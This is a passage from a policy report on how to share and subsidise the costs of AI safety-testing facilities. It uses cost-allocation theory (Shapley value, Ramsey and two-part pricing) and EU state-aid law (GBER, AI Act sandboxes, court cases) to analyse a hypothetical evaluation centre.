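| S, L, M | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| M, S, L | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| M, L, S | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| L, S, M | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| L, M, S | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Average | 0.67 | 2.17 | 8.17 |

When costs are nested there is a much quicker route to the same answer. Airlines that share a runway are the classic case, because a runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves every smaller one. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found that a rule somebody had already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value. Under this rule, all users share the cost of the first level equally, all except the smallest share the extra cost of the second level, and so on. If there are n users in order of need and cᵢ is the cost of the level that user i needs, user i pays:

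xᵢ = c₁/n + (c₂ − c₁)/(n − 1) + … + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(n − i + 1)

S, M and L each pay a third of the £2 million bench. M and L each pay half of the extra £3 million for the sandbox, and L pays the whole £6 million for the enclave. These charges pass the tests because L contributes to the bench and the sandbox, so S and M together can never pay more than the cost of those two. *Cost Allocation for Inertia and Frequency Response Ancillary Services* (2023) uses the same reasoning to show that the Shapley value is subsidy-free for the reserves that an electricity grid holds in case a generator fails.

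The choice of what to count as a user greatly affects the charges. Young reproduces figures from *Aircraft Landing Fees* (Littlechild and Thompson, 1977) that count each landing at Birmingham airport in 1968–69 as one user. A runway for the Boeing 707 cost less than twice as much as one for the smallest aircraft on the list, the Fokker Friendship. But the charge per landing was £162.24 for the 707 and £4.86 for the Friendship, because only 22 landings a year shared the cost of the last stretch of runway.

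A testing facility could count evaluations instead of developers as its users. If S buys three evaluations a year, M seven and L twenty-five, the Shapley shares become £0.17 million, £1.06 million and £9.77 million. Both methods pass the tests, but S pays about a quarter as much when evaluations are counted. Young raises the same difficulty with a lecturer whose hosts share his air fare, where either the hosts or the individual lectures could count as the users.

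The main argument for the Shapley value is that it follows from a few modest principles. Young assumes that users with the same effect on costs pay the same, and adds two conditions. Under the "dummy" condition, a user who adds nothing to the cost of any group pays nothing. Under additivity, dividing each part of a budget separately and adding up the charges gives the same result as dividing the whole budget at once. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* (1982) reaches the same conclusion from properties chosen specifically for runways.

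The Shapley value also never lowers one member's charge because the total cost has risen, as some other methods can. The nucleolus, for example, is the division that stays as far as possible from breaking any of the stand-alone limits. In the Swedish case it would have cut one group's bill by 0.49 million crowns when the total cost rose by 4 million. A facility that recalculated its charges every year would find it hard to justify such a cut to the other developers after an overspend.

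The Shapley value may fail the stand-alone test when costs are not nested. Young's example is a set of dams that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public agency, built for navigation, flood control and power. When Young raised the total cost to $515 million to represent an overrun, navigation and power together owed $380.1 million under the Shapley value, more than the $378.8 million that a project for those two purposes alone would have cost.

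Sometimes no division avoids cross-subsidy. In another of Young's examples, serving any one of three users costs 6, any two cost 7 and all three cost 11. If no pair may pay more than 7, the payments of the three possible pairs add up to at most 21. That sum counts each user twice, so the three users together pay at most 10.5, which is less than the 11 needed. This could easily happen in a testing facility if one secure room had space for two developers' teams and a third team needed a room of its own.

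### Other divisions that pass the tests

Suppose that the developers' revenues are in the ratio 1 to 9 to 90. A split by revenue charges S £0.11 million, M £0.99 million and L £9.90 million. It passes both tests, and so do several other divisions (in £ million):

| Division | S | M | L | Passes the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | No |
| Each pays for the equipment that only it and larger users need | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | Yes |
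| Nucleolus | 1.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | Yes |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 2.17 | 8.17 | Yes |
| Revenue | 0.11 | 0.99 | 9.90 | Yes |
| L pays everything | 0 | 0 | 11.00 | Yes |

L's charge can be anything from £6 million to £11 million, so a regulator needs a further principle to choose within this range. One that Thomson discusses is that each of n users should pay at least 1/n of its own stand-alone cost, because that is what it would pay if every user had the same needs. Here S would have to pay at least £0.67 million and M at least £1.67 million, so the revenue split fails this test. M could reply that ability to pay is a better principle than use, and the theory of cross-subsidy does not settle which is better.

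The revenue split passes the tests only because revenue and need happen to rise together. If S were a large, established company with one simple AI product and L were a young company with one very capable model, the revenue ratio might be 90 to 9 to 1. S would then pay £9.90 million for a £2 million bench, and L would pay £0.11 million although it adds £6 million to the cost. Anyone designing a levy on revenue should therefore retest it whenever the companies or their products change.

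### When taxpayers pay part of the bill

If taxpayers pay 60% of every Shapley share, every developer gets the same percentage discount, but taxpayers pay £4.90 million towards L's share and only £0.40 million towards S's. L pays £3.27 million and has an incremental cost of £6 million, so it receives a subsidy of at least £2.73 million. This is a minimum because it counts only the cost that would disappear if L left. M and L together pay £4.13 million and add £9 million to the total cost, so their combined subsidy is at least £4.87 million.

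The stand-alone test does not reveal any of this. L pays £3.27 million, far less than the £11 million it would cost to serve L alone, and every other user and group also passes. *Maximizing US Postal Service Profits from Competitive Products* warns that the choice between the tests involves "some nuances" when an enterprise does not break even, as is the case for a facility with public funding. One solution is to count taxpayers as a fourth payer who needs no equipment. Their stand-alone cost is then zero and they pay £6.60 million, so the allocation fails the stand-alone test, as it should.

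If the facility also spends £4 million a year on research into better evaluation methods and publishes all of it, the total rises to £15 million. The research would cost £4 million whichever developers took part, so L still adds £6 million, and M and L together still add £9 million. The Shapley value is additive, so the facility can divide the research budget separately from the equipment budget. If the public is the user of the research, the developers are "dummies" in that part of the calculation, meaning they add no cost, and the public pays the whole £4 million through taxes. The Shapley shares of the equipment remain £0.67 million, £2.17 million and £8.17 million.

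Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for the research through a levy, which would instead move money from the companies to the public.

The result depends on honest accounting, because a facility could label almost anything as research. Suppose its researchers really do use the bench and the sandbox. The public is then a fourth user with the same needs as M, and the Shapley shares of the equipment are £0.50 million for S, £1.50 million each for M and the public, and £7.50 million for L. Taxpayers could pay up to £5 million of the equipment cost and the allocation would still pass the tests. They could not pay for any of the enclave, which only L needs, so L would owe at least £6 million.

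Voluntary contributions are a poor way to fund published research because the facility cannot exclude people who do not pay. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) compares goods with and without exclusion on the cost of providing the good plus the value lost by people who go without it. It considers procedures that never run a deficit and never reward users for misreporting how much they value the good. With n users, the worst-case total under any such procedure is at least 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the lowest achievable total, or about 5.2 times for a hundred users. If the good must go to everybody or nobody, the multiple is at least n − 1 + 1/n, or about 99 for a hundred users. Real cases will usually be far from these extremes, but the gap helps to explain why access fees can cover the cost of a test bench while published research often needs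 tax funding.

### Four ways to price an evaluation

The example so far has included only fixed costs. Now suppose each evaluation adds £0.1 million for computing and specialists' time. At a price of £0.1 million per evaluation, S would buy three a year, M seven and L twenty-five. Each developer would buy one fewer for every £0.1 million increase in the price. The facility still has to raise £11 million a year for its equipment.

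Under marginal-cost pricing, the facility charges only the extra cost of each evaluation, £0.1 million. Young describes this as the economic ideal, because a developer goes without an evaluation only if it values the evaluation at less than that cost. The price is low for small developers, and the three developers together buy 35 evaluations. But the charges contribute nothing to the equipment, so taxpayers pay £11 million, of which at least £6 million is a subsidy to L.

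Under full-cost pricing, the price of each evaluation includes an equal share of the fixed cost. Dividing £11 million by 35 and adding the running cost gives a price of about £0.41 million. At that price the developers would buy only about 26 evaluations, so the price would have to rise again. It settles at £0.6 million, when S buys none, M buys two and L buys twenty. There is no cross-subsidy, but the small developer is priced out and the total number of evaluations falls to 22.

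Ramsey pricing is an attempt to raise the same money with less damage, by charging more to customers who are less likely to cut their purchases. In its simplest form the rule is:

(p − c)/p = k/ε

where p is the price, c is the marginal cost, ε is the percentage fall in purchases for each 1% rise in price, and k is a number the facility sets just high enough to cover its costs. With these demands, S would pay about £0.16 million for each evaluation, M £0.24 million and L £0.60 million. Each developer would buy about a fifth fewer than under marginal-cost pricing, and the total would be about 28.

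Small developers do well in this case because they are the most sensitive to price. That could easily change if a law required S to have outsiders test its model but let L use its own staff. S would then be the captive customer, and Ramsey pricing would give it the larger mark-up. Young quotes the economist W. Arthur Lewis, who imagined a bridge toll under which a man on the way to see his dying father "is mulcted thoroughly" and a sightseer pays little. Young also points out that Ramsey prices may fail the tests for cross-subsidy. In 1985 Ramsey prices had found little acceptance in practice, partly because regulators may not know how sensitive each customer is to price. A new testing facility with a handful of customers would know even less.

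A two-part tariff consists of an annual fee towards the fixed costs and a charge of £0.1 million for each evaluation. Once a developer has paid its fee, it has no reason to ration its evaluations, so it buys as many as under marginal-cost pricing. With fees in proportion to revenue, the results of the four rules are:

| Pricing rule | Price of one evaluation (£ million) | Evaluations bought by S, M and L | Taxpayers pay (£ million) |
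|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 0.10 | 3, 7, 25 | 11 |
| Full cost | 0.60 | 0, 2, 20 | 0 |
| Ramsey | 0.16, 0.24, 0.60 | about 2.4, 5.6, 20 | 0 |
| Two-part tariff | 0.10, plus an annual fee of 0.11, 0.99 or 9.90 | 3, 7, 25 | 0 |

The two-part tariff looks like the best of the four rules for a shared testing facility, provided that the fee does not drive small developers away. Even 35 evaluations may be too few if private buyers capture only part of the value of a good test, as Esposito and Zhang assume of those who produce tests. That would be a reason to sell some safety evaluations below marginal cost. A government could record the difference openly as a subsidy and justify it by the public benefit. None of the four rules affects the assessor's incentive to please whoever pays.

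### Developers that decline to take part

The fee in a two-part tariff can keep developers out. With the demands above, the yearly value of evaluations to each developer exceeds their running cost by £0.45 million for S (three evaluations), £2.45 million for M (seven) and £31.25 million for L (twenty-five).

Suppose the facility sets the fees at the Shapley shares, counting each developer as one user. S would have to pay £0.67 million for a benefit of £0.45 million, so it declines. M and L now share the bench, and M's fee rises from £2.17 million to £2.50 million. That is slightly more than the £2.45 million M gains, so M leaves too, and L pays the whole £11 million. The equipment costs the same as before, but S and M have lost benefits worth £2.90 million a year and L pays £2.83 million more. A subsidy-free division can therefore leave everybody worse off if the smaller users are free to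 refuse it.

Fees in proportion to revenue would have kept all three developers as members. So would Shapley shares that count each evaluation as a user, but a developer could then cut its fee by buying fewer evaluations, a milder form of the problem with full-cost pricing. A government could also make membership compulsory. S would then pay £0.67 million for something worth £0.45 million to it, which the government might defend because the public also benefits from the testing of S's models.

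### Developers that misreport their needs

If a facility charges by need and relies on developers to report their needs, they have a reason to understate them. Suppose M claims under the Shapley rule that it needs only the basic bench. Its fee falls from £2.17 million to £0.67 million and L's rises by £1.50 million, while the total cost stays the same. The facility can discourage this by refusing to let M use the sandbox. L is harder to deter from claiming that it does not need the enclave. It would save £6 million a year, and nobody outside the company would be able to test its model with full access to the weights. The facility or a regulator should therefore decide which level of testing a model needs.

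A revenue split, by contrast, encourages companies to exaggerate their needs. If M asks for another £2 million of equipment, it pays only £0.18 million of the cost. A revenue split also gives companies a reason to understate their revenue, which is a particular problem with those that sell AI as one part of a larger product.

No method of dividing a shared facility's full cost can guarantee both that users report truthfully how much they value the service and that the facility buys the best amount of equipment. Theodore Groves explains why in a chapter of the book that Young edited, using the example of a company that provides a shared computing service to its divisions without knowing how much each division values it.

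The facility can get honest reports if it gives up on full cost recovery. In the example, it could charge each developer £11 million minus what the others say the equipment is worth to them, or nothing if the result is negative. L would pay £8.10 million (11 − 0.45 − 2.45), and S and M would pay nothing. No developer can lower its bill by lying, because the bill depends only on what the others report. All three take part, but the facility is £2.90 million short and taxpayers must cover the difference. The deficit also brings back a cross-subsidy, because M and L together pay £8.10 million but add £9 million to the cost.

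Moulin and Shenker (2001), in *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, show that this is a general problem. They consider services in which an extra user adds less to the cost the more users there already are, which includes the nested costs of S, M and L. A procedure that gives nobody a reason to lie cannot both cover the cost exactly and serve the set of users with the greatest total benefit net of cost.

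Young is more optimistic about bidding. Each user bids for the service, the organiser serves the group whose total bids exceed the cost of serving it by the most, and each member of that group pays its bid. Users will bid less than the service is worth to them, but Young proves that there is a set of bids that no user or group would gain by changing. With those bids, the organiser serves the right users and covers the cost.

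For the Tennessee dams, Young supposes benefits of $125 million for navigation, $150 million for flood control and $275 million for power. One stable set of bids was about $45.2 million, $117.3 million and $250.1 million, which together equalled the cost of $412.6 million. Navigation paid exactly its incremental cost, and power paid exactly its stand-alone cost. In experiments with six participants, based on the Swedish water example, the bidding usually reached a subsidy-free division, or nearly so, within ten bids. A testing facility may have only three or four large customers, and because they would bid against each other repeatedly, they would find it easier to agree in advance to bid low.

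## EU state-aid law applied to an evaluation facility

EU state-aid law concerns whether a government has favoured some companies over others, whereas economists compare what each developer pays with what it costs to serve. Under Article 107(1) of the EU treaty, state aid is an advantage that a member state grants selectively to an undertaking (roughly, a business), through state resources, in a way that distorts competition and affects trade between member states. If any of these elements is missing, there is no state aid.

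If a measure meets all the criteria for state aid, the government must normally notify the European Commission and wait for its approval before paying. If the government pays without approval and the Commission finds the aid incompatible with the single market, the Commission orders the government to recover the money, with interest, from whoever benefited. The Commission can go back ten years, so a developer that accepted free tests could get a bill for them long afterwards.

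Suppose a member state spends €20 million on a centre that tests AI models. A state-controlled foundation owns the centre, and a private company operates it under contract. The building and equipment last ten years, so they cost €2 million a year. Permanent staff cost another €2 million a year, and each of the centre's 50 tests a year adds €20,000. The full cost is €5 million a year, or €100,000 a test, but developers pay only €20,000 a test.

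Aid could reach the foundation, which gets a centre it did not pay for, the operator, if its contract is generous, or the developers, through cheap tests. The Commission examines the owner, the operator and the users separately, so a government may comply with the rules for one and break them for another.

### Undertakings and public tasks

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Höfner* (1991) that an undertaking is any body engaged in an economic activity, regardless of its legal form or how it is funded. An economic activity means offering goods or services on a market, which the developers plainly do. Whether the foundation and the operator do so depends on the kind of testing, and their non-profit or private status does not settle this.

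Testing is not an economic activity when it is part of the state's exercise of public power. In *Diego Calì* (1997), a company that loaded chemicals in the port of Genoa refused to pay for compulsory pollution monitoring. The port authority had given the work to a separate company, which charged port users for it. The Court held that this monitoring was an essential function of the state, so the monitoring company was not acting as an undertaking, even though it charged fees. A state body that monitors AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and charges every developer for it, could make a similar argument.

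Italy's private certification companies check whether builders are fit to bid for public works. In *SOA Nazionale Costruttori* (2013), the Court of Justice treated them as undertakings because they competed for customers and worked for profit, even though the law required the certificates. Licensed private assessors of AI systems would probably be undertakings for the same reason.

The imagined centre could resemble either case. If a regulator chooses which models to test, can compel developers to submit them, and uses the results to enforce the law, the centre is probably carrying out a public task. The Commission's power to evaluate advanced models under the AI Act is an example. If developers apply for tests, choose the date and use the findings to improve or advertise their products, the centre is providing them with a service, whether or not it charges for it.

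State institutes that test models by agreement with developers fall between the two. They act for public safety, but they cannot compel anybody, and a developer could hire a private specialist to do some of the same work. In its 2016 notice on the meaning of state aid, the Commission accepts that the boundary can shift as markets develop. A state institute that was the only tester of its kind in 2023 might therefore be competing with private firms a few years later, even if its work has not changed.

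The public-task argument also covers only the tester. A developer is still an undertaking, and a detailed report on how to repair its model may benefit it.

### Research and the 20% limit

Research is the other main activity that can fall outside the state-aid rules. The Commission's 2022 framework for research aid classes independent research as non-economic if its purpose is to add to knowledge, and does the same for the wide, non-exclusive publication of results. The state can therefore pay the full cost of a centre's work to develop new evaluation methods and publish them openly.

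Joint research with a developer can also qualify, but only if it is "effective collaboration". The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014* (2014), known as the General Block Exemption Regulation or GBER, defines this as a project in which independent parties jointly decide the scope, contribute to the work and share the risks and results. Contract research does not count. For example, the centre would be collaborating if it designed a new test for deception with a developer and both published it, but it would be providing a service if the developer sent a model and received a report, even one written by university scientists.

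Many facilities would do both economic and non-economic work. Under the 2022 framework, public funding of a research facility can fall wholly outside the state-aid rules if the facility's economic use is purely ancillary. To qualify, the economic work must use the same equipment, staff and other inputs as the research, and take up no more than 20% of the facility's capacity each year.

If the centre has 10,000 machine-hours a year, it can sell 1,500 of them to developers and stay within the limit, but selling 2,500 would exceed it. Because the limit applies to capacity and not income, a few expensive tests use less of the limit than many cheap ones. The requirement that both activities use the same inputs may be harder to meet. A guarded room that the centre built only for commercial tests of unreleased models would not be an input to its research, however few hours the tests took.

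### The Leipzig/Halle ruling

Under EU state-aid law, building infrastructure can itself be an economic activity if the infrastructure will be used commercially. The courts confirmed this in a case about Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany, where public shareholders had provided €350 million for a new runway and related works, and the delivery company DHL was moving its European hub from Brussels. The EU's General Court ruled in 2011 that building the runway could not be separated from its commercial use, since the airport would charge airlines to use it. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2012. Governments had previously argued that building infrastructure was a matter of public policy and that the state-aid rules applied only to companies that later used it.

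On this reasoning, a government that expects to sell testing at a test centre cannot avoid state-aid rules by calling the centre "public infrastructure". The intended use has to be clear before the government pays for the building.

The ruling still allows for public funding that is only partly aid. The General Court annulled the part of the Commission's decision that set the aid at the full €350 million, because that sum included spending on public tasks such as security, which was not aid. A test centre could likewise exclude from the aid amount the cost of the rooms where a regulator carries out compulsory inspections. It would need records of who uses what, since a general statement that AI safety is in the public interest would not show how to split the costs.

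### State resources

A grant from a national budget uses state resources, as do free hours on a government's computers. If the Commission awards EU money directly and national authorities have no say in its use, the money does not come from a member state, so Article 107(1) does not apply to it. The AI Office's payments to METR, for example, would not be state aid. EU money does count as a state resource if a national ministry distributes it at its own discretion.

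A pooled fund is harder to assess. Suppose a government makes every large developer pay a levy into a fund that pays for testing. The fact that the money comes from the industry does not settle whether the fund involves state aid, because in 2013 the Court reached opposite conclusions on two compulsory schemes.

In *Doux Élevage*, French turkey producers and traders had agreed to pay for promotion and research through their trade association, and the government made the payments compulsory for the whole sector. The Court held that the money remained private because the association decided how to use it and the state never had it at its disposal. In *Vent de Colère*, French electricity consumers paid a charge that compensated companies for buying wind power at high prices. The Court found that this scheme used state resources because the state had set it up by law and a public body managed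 the money.

A levy that developers design and control through their own association is therefore more likely to fall outside the state-aid rules than one that a public agency collects and spends. But Kalkar and colleagues designed their pooled fund to keep developers from controlling it, and if the government appointed its administrator, the fund would look more like a state resource. The state would then have to check whether any developer receives testing worth more than it pays into the fund, a check the state should also make under the economic tests.

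### Advantage to the owner, the operator and the users

An advantage is a benefit that a company would not have obtained under normal market conditions, including relief from a cost it would normally bear.

The *GEMO* case (2003) is probably the closest precedent for free safety testing. France collected and destroyed animal carcasses and slaughterhouse waste free of charge for farmers and slaughterhouses, and paid for it with a tax on retailers' meat purchases. A supermarket company sought a refund of the tax. The Court held that disposing of the waste was a normal cost of the farmers' and slaughterhouses' business, so the free service was state aid to them, even though it protected public health.

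The same argument applies to developers if outside testing is a normal cost of selling an AI system. It is strongest where the law requires testing. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and adversarially test them. If a state centre does that work for free, it takes over a cost that the law places on the developer. The argument is weaker for tests that no developer would buy, such as an experiment that measures a risk to the public and whose results the developer sees only when everybody else does.

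The state's investment gives the foundation, as owner, an advantage unless the state invests on terms that a private investor would accept. No private investor would spend €20 million on a centre that charges €20,000 for a test that costs €100,000. The operator can most easily avoid an advantage by winning the contract in an open tender, since competition should remove any excess payment. But few organisations can evaluate advanced models, so there may be only one serious bidder, which would give less assurance about the price.

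The Commission's 2016 notice includes a rule for users that resembles the incremental test in economics. When an infrastructure is open to all and not dedicated to particular users, a contract with a user can pass the market test if its price covers all the costs that result from the contract, plus a reasonable profit. The imagined centre's price of €20,000 narrowly fails because it covers the extra cost of a test but no profit. A price of €25,000 might pass, although it is still far below the average cost of €100,000.

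That standard is much more lenient than full-cost pricing, and it may be too lenient if every contract relies on it, because nobody would then pay for the building. It is also unavailable for a facility built around one customer. The GBER defines "dedicated infrastructure" as infrastructure built for companies identifiable in advance and tailored to their needs. A secure enclave that only one leading developer will use fits this definition, so the price to that developer would have to cover the enclave as well as the test.

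### Selectivity, competition and trade

A measure is selective if it benefits some companies and not others in a comparable position. A testing service for AI developers benefits one industry, which is usually enough to make it selective. Opening the centre to every developer in the EU removes favouritism between developers but does not make the service a general measure, such as a cut in the main rate of company tax.

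Admission decisions can be a second source of selectivity if the centre's director is free to choose which models to test. Published criteria limit this discretion, such as a rule that the centre tests every model above a set capability level in order of planned release. The centre could also avoid giving out private benefits by sending the detailed results only to the regulator and publishing the rest.

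A government can rarely avoid the state-aid rules by disputing the last two elements, distortion of competition and effect on trade between member states. A threat of distortion is enough, and developers sell their models in every member state, so a subsidy to one of them is likely to affect trade. This is true even if the developer is American, because it competes with European firms for European customers. A centre that tested only a town council's own chatbot might have a purely local effect, but it would have few developers as customers.

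Under the EU's 2023 *de minimis* rules, support to one undertaking does not count as state aid if it totals no more than €300,000 from one member state over three years. Companies under common control count as one undertaking. At a discount of €80,000 a test, a developer could receive three discounted tests in that period, but not four. Developers that release several models a year, each needing several kinds of test, would soon exceed the limit.

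### Conditions for research and testing infrastructure

The General Block Exemption Regulation (GBER) exempts many kinds of state aid from prior approval if they meet set conditions, and two of its articles cover facilities of this kind. Article 26 covers research infrastructures, which scientists use to do research. Article 26a, which the Commission added in 2023, covers testing and experimentation infrastructures, such as test beds and pilot lines, whose users are mainly companies developing and testing products.

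| | Research infrastructure (Article 26) | Testing and experimentation infrastructure (Article 26a) |
|---|---|---|
| Price to users | Market price | Market price, or cost plus a reasonable margin if there is no market price |
| Access | Open to several users on transparent and non-discriminatory terms | The same |
| Better terms for co-funders | Only for companies that finance at least 10% of the investment, in proportion to their contribution, on published terms | The same |
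| Separate accounts for economic and non-economic work | Required | No such rule in the article |
| Maximum aid as a share of investment | 50%, or 60% with money from two or more member states or selection at EU level | 25%, rising to 40%, 50% or 60% for a large, medium or small enterprise |
| Repayment if economic use grows | Required where the state funds both kinds of work | No such rule in the article |

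The difference in the price rules matters for AI evaluation because there may be no market price. Few organisations sell the most advanced tests, and METR, for example, does not charge developers. Article 26a allows for this by accepting a price based on cost, but its wording does not make clear whether the cost includes the part of the building that the state paid for. At the imagined centre, a 10% margin on the full cost gives a price of €110,000 a test. If the state had paid a quarter of the €20 million and the centre left that part out, the price would be €99,000. A price of €20,000 would be far too low on either reading.

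Article 26a raises the aid limit by 10 percentage points if a medium-sized enterprise owns the centre and by 20 if a small one does. Any owner can get 10 more if two member states fund the centre or the EU has selected it, and 5 more if at least 80% of its yearly capacity goes to small and medium-sized firms. But under the GBER's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, a body in which public authorities control a quarter or more of the votes usually counts as large, whatever its size. The state's foundation would therefore start at 25%, or €5 million. It could get at most 40%, or €8 million, and only by keeping at least 80% of its capacity for smaller firms, which conflicts with the purpose of a centre meant to test the leading developers.

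Article 26 is more generous and works well for a centre that does both research and paid testing. Suppose scientists use 60% of a €20 million centre for published research and developers use 40% for paid tests. The state can pay all €12 million for the research part and half of the €8 million for the paid part, a total of €16 million. The remaining €4 million has to come from elsewhere on normal commercial terms. If paid testing later grows to 60% of use, the permitted total falls to €14 million and the state has to recover €2 million.

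Neither article lets the state pay for the whole of a centre that sells tests. To fund the imagined centre, the government would have to bring its commercial use within the 20% limit, find other investors, or notify the plan and persuade the Commission that the benefits outweigh the distortion of competition. It would also have to notify aid above the GBER's current thresholds, which are €35 million for a research infrastructure and €25 million for a testing infrastructure.

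Both articles also cover only investment in assets, and an evaluation centre's main cost is staff. A private set of test questions could qualify, because the European Commission counts know-how and other intellectual property as intangible assets, although such a set loses its value much faster than a building does. Article 27, on "innovation clusters" of companies and research bodies that share facilities, does allow aid for running costs. The aid can cover up to half of the eligible costs for up to ten years, but these are the staff and administrative costs of managing the facilities, encouraging collaboration and organising training. Testers' pay for examining one developer's model does not seem to fit.

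The rule for co-funders affects the deals that developers now offer governments. A developer that put €3 million in cash into the €20 million centre would have financed 15% and could get proportionately better terms, perhaps a larger discount or reserved time. A developer that put in €1 million, or 5%, could not get better terms. Free model credits would probably not count, since they pay for running tests and not for building the centre. A government would struggle to justify giving a donor of credits priority in the queue under Article 26 or 26a.

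Some of the GBER's general conditions also affect who can use a centre. A government loses the exemption if it requires beneficiaries to have their headquarters in its territory, though it may require a local branch by the time it pays the aid. The exemption also excludes most aid to "undertakings in difficulty", which include some companies that have lost more than half of their share capital. This could exclude young AI companies, many of which lose money for years, because the loss test starts to apply to a small firm three years after its foundation.

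### Cheap tests for small firms

A discount to users needs its own justification. Article 28 provides one, but only for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. The state can pay up to half the cost of "innovation support services", which include testing, experimentation and certification. It can pay the whole cost if the firm receives no more than €220,000 for such services and related advice in any three years. If each test costs €100,000, a small developer could have two free tests in that time.

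A recital to the 2023 amendment confirms that these services cover work on artificial intelligence. They may not cover every safety evaluation, because the definition refers to services "for the purpose of developing more effective or technologically advanced products". A test that helps a firm repair its model fits this definition easily, but one that only records how dangerous the model is fits less well. A legal duty to have the test does not seem to rule out support. Article 31 of the same regulation bars states from subsidising training that national law makes compulsory, but Article 28 has no similar rule about testing.

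Large developers, whose models most need expensive evaluation, get nothing from Article 28. They can receive free testing only if it is a public task, falls within the €300,000 allowance, or has the Commission's approval. For a small firm, €220,000 is also not much, since Epoch AI's attempts on the Erdős conjectures alone cost about $220,000.

Discounts that comply with the GBER can be hard to see. Governments have to publish individual awards above €100,000, but an €80,000 discount on one test would not reach that figure. Since January 2026, member states have also had to record *de minimis* support in a central register, which should make the smaller sums easier to trace. A discount can also stay hidden if the centre never works out the market value of what it gives away.

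### The replacement regulation

The current GBER expires on 31 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation*, the Commission consulted on a replacement from 25 February to 23 April 2026 and planned to adopt it at the end of the year, so that it could take effect on 1 January 2027. The Commission then scheduled a meeting with member states for 1 September to present a revised draft. The Guild, an association of research universities, was still commenting on a draft on 28 October in its position paper *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026), so the Commission had apparently not adopted the replacement by then. If the replacement is late, most existing schemes will still be covered for six months after the current regulation expires.

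Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, a commentary by a legal publisher on the February text, lists several changes that would affect test centres:

- The rules on research infrastructures and on testing and experimentation infrastructures would move into one article. This could help a centre that serves both scientists and companies, depending on which price rule and aid limits the final text contains.
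- Governments would have to recover excess aid for only ten years, instead of over the whole life of the project. The change matters for buildings, but hardly for AI processors, which are out of date well before then.
- A state that hands the construction, operation or renting of infrastructure to somebody else would have to do so through an unconditional competitive process. It could not simply appoint an evaluator that it already trusts and keep the exemption.
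- Some kinds of aid to small firms and for research could cover a larger share of the costs if the total amount was small.
- Some start-ups could receive research aid even though their losses make them "undertakings in difficulty".

The Guild wants more for university spin-offs, including access to research, testing and experimentation infrastructures. The request is reasonable because a spin-off is often too young to pay a market price, but access below that price would still be aid to a company that competes with others. The Commission presented a revised text in September, so some of the February changes may not survive.

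### The EU's testing and experimentation facilities

The EU already has a network of AI test centres of this kind. In January 2023 it began to fund four sets of testing and experimentation facilities, one each for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. Their combined budget is about €220 million over five years, roughly half from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and half from national sources. Consortia of universities, research institutes and companies run the facilities, and developers use them to test products such as farm robots and medical software in realistic conditions. The facilities do not specialise in testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

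Each group sets its own prices. Small firms can generally get a discount, while large firms generally pay the full price. The discounts can rely on Article 28 or the *de minimis* allowance, provided that someone calculates the full price first.

When the EU and a member state share the funding, only the member state's share is state aid, as long as the EU awards its share directly. If a small firm gets a €100,000 test free and each funder covers half, €50,000 is state aid. The GBER lets a government leave such EU money out when it applies the aid limits, if total public funding stays within the maximum that EU rules allow. A firm could then get free testing worth more than the €220,000 limit.

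The institute that runs the test can avoid being a beneficiary itself. Under the 2022 research framework, a research body counts as a mere intermediary if it can show how much public money it received and that it passed on the whole benefit, for example through lower prices. It must also gain no further advantage from being chosen, which an open tender can ensure. If the institute received €100,000 to provide a test and cut the price by only €70,000, it would have to account for the remaining €30,000.

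This arrangement would be a sensible model for how the imagined centre treats small developers. The centre would publish a full price of about €110,000, record the discount it gives each small firm, and charge large developers the full price. It could no longer charge everyone €20,000.

### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act also requires each member state to take part in at least one AI regulatory sandbox. This is a legal arrangement, not a sealed computing environment. For a limited period, a regulator supervises a company while it develops and tests an AI system before release, and advises it on how to comply with the Act. At the end, the company receives a report it can use as evidence of compliance. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith also avoids administrative fines under the Act for what it does in the sandbox.

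Small firms get priority access to AI regulatory sandboxes and, under Article 58 of the AI Act, take part free of charge, although regulators may recover exceptional costs. The regulator is exercising public power, so it is not an undertaking, but its advice and report are still useful to the company.

A government has a good defence against a claim that the free place itself is state aid. A measure is state aid only if it results from a decision of the member state, and a government that merely carries out a clear obligation under EU law has made no such decision. The defence covers only what the Act requires. If the regulator also provides computing, or hires specialists to attack the company's model and repair its weaknesses, the government has chosen to give that extra help and must assess it like any other benefit. Under the Act, regulators are expected to direct small firms to testing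 and experimentation facilities where relevant, but tests there remain a separate service with a price.

The Act does not require free places for large developers. A government that gave them free supervision would have to rely on the public-task argument. Giving them free technical testing would raise the same problem as in *GEMO*.

### Decisions on comparable centres

The Commission does not appear to have published a state-aid decision on any facility that evaluates AI systems. This is not good evidence that such facilities involve no aid, because governments can usually fund them without asking the Commission for approval. A modest test centre that meets the conditions of the General Block Exemption Regulation (GBER) does not need an individual decision, and neither does one that a government has classed as a public task. According to the Commission, member states reported 6,509 measures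 under the GBER in 2024, or 69% of all active aid measures, up from 41% in 2014.

Competitors could still force a ruling. A private evaluator that loses customers to a free state centre, or a developer that fails to get a place, can complain to the Commission, or go to a national court if the government did not notify aid that it should have. Until one of them does, the legal position of a state institute that tests the largest developers' models before release, by agreement and free of charge, depends on analogies with pollution monitoring in Genoa and carcass disposal in France. The pollution case supports the institute if it is really supervising the developers, while the carcass case supports the complainant if the institute is doing work that the developers would otherwise have had to buy.

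## Subsidy and user-charge rules in trade law, the UK and the US

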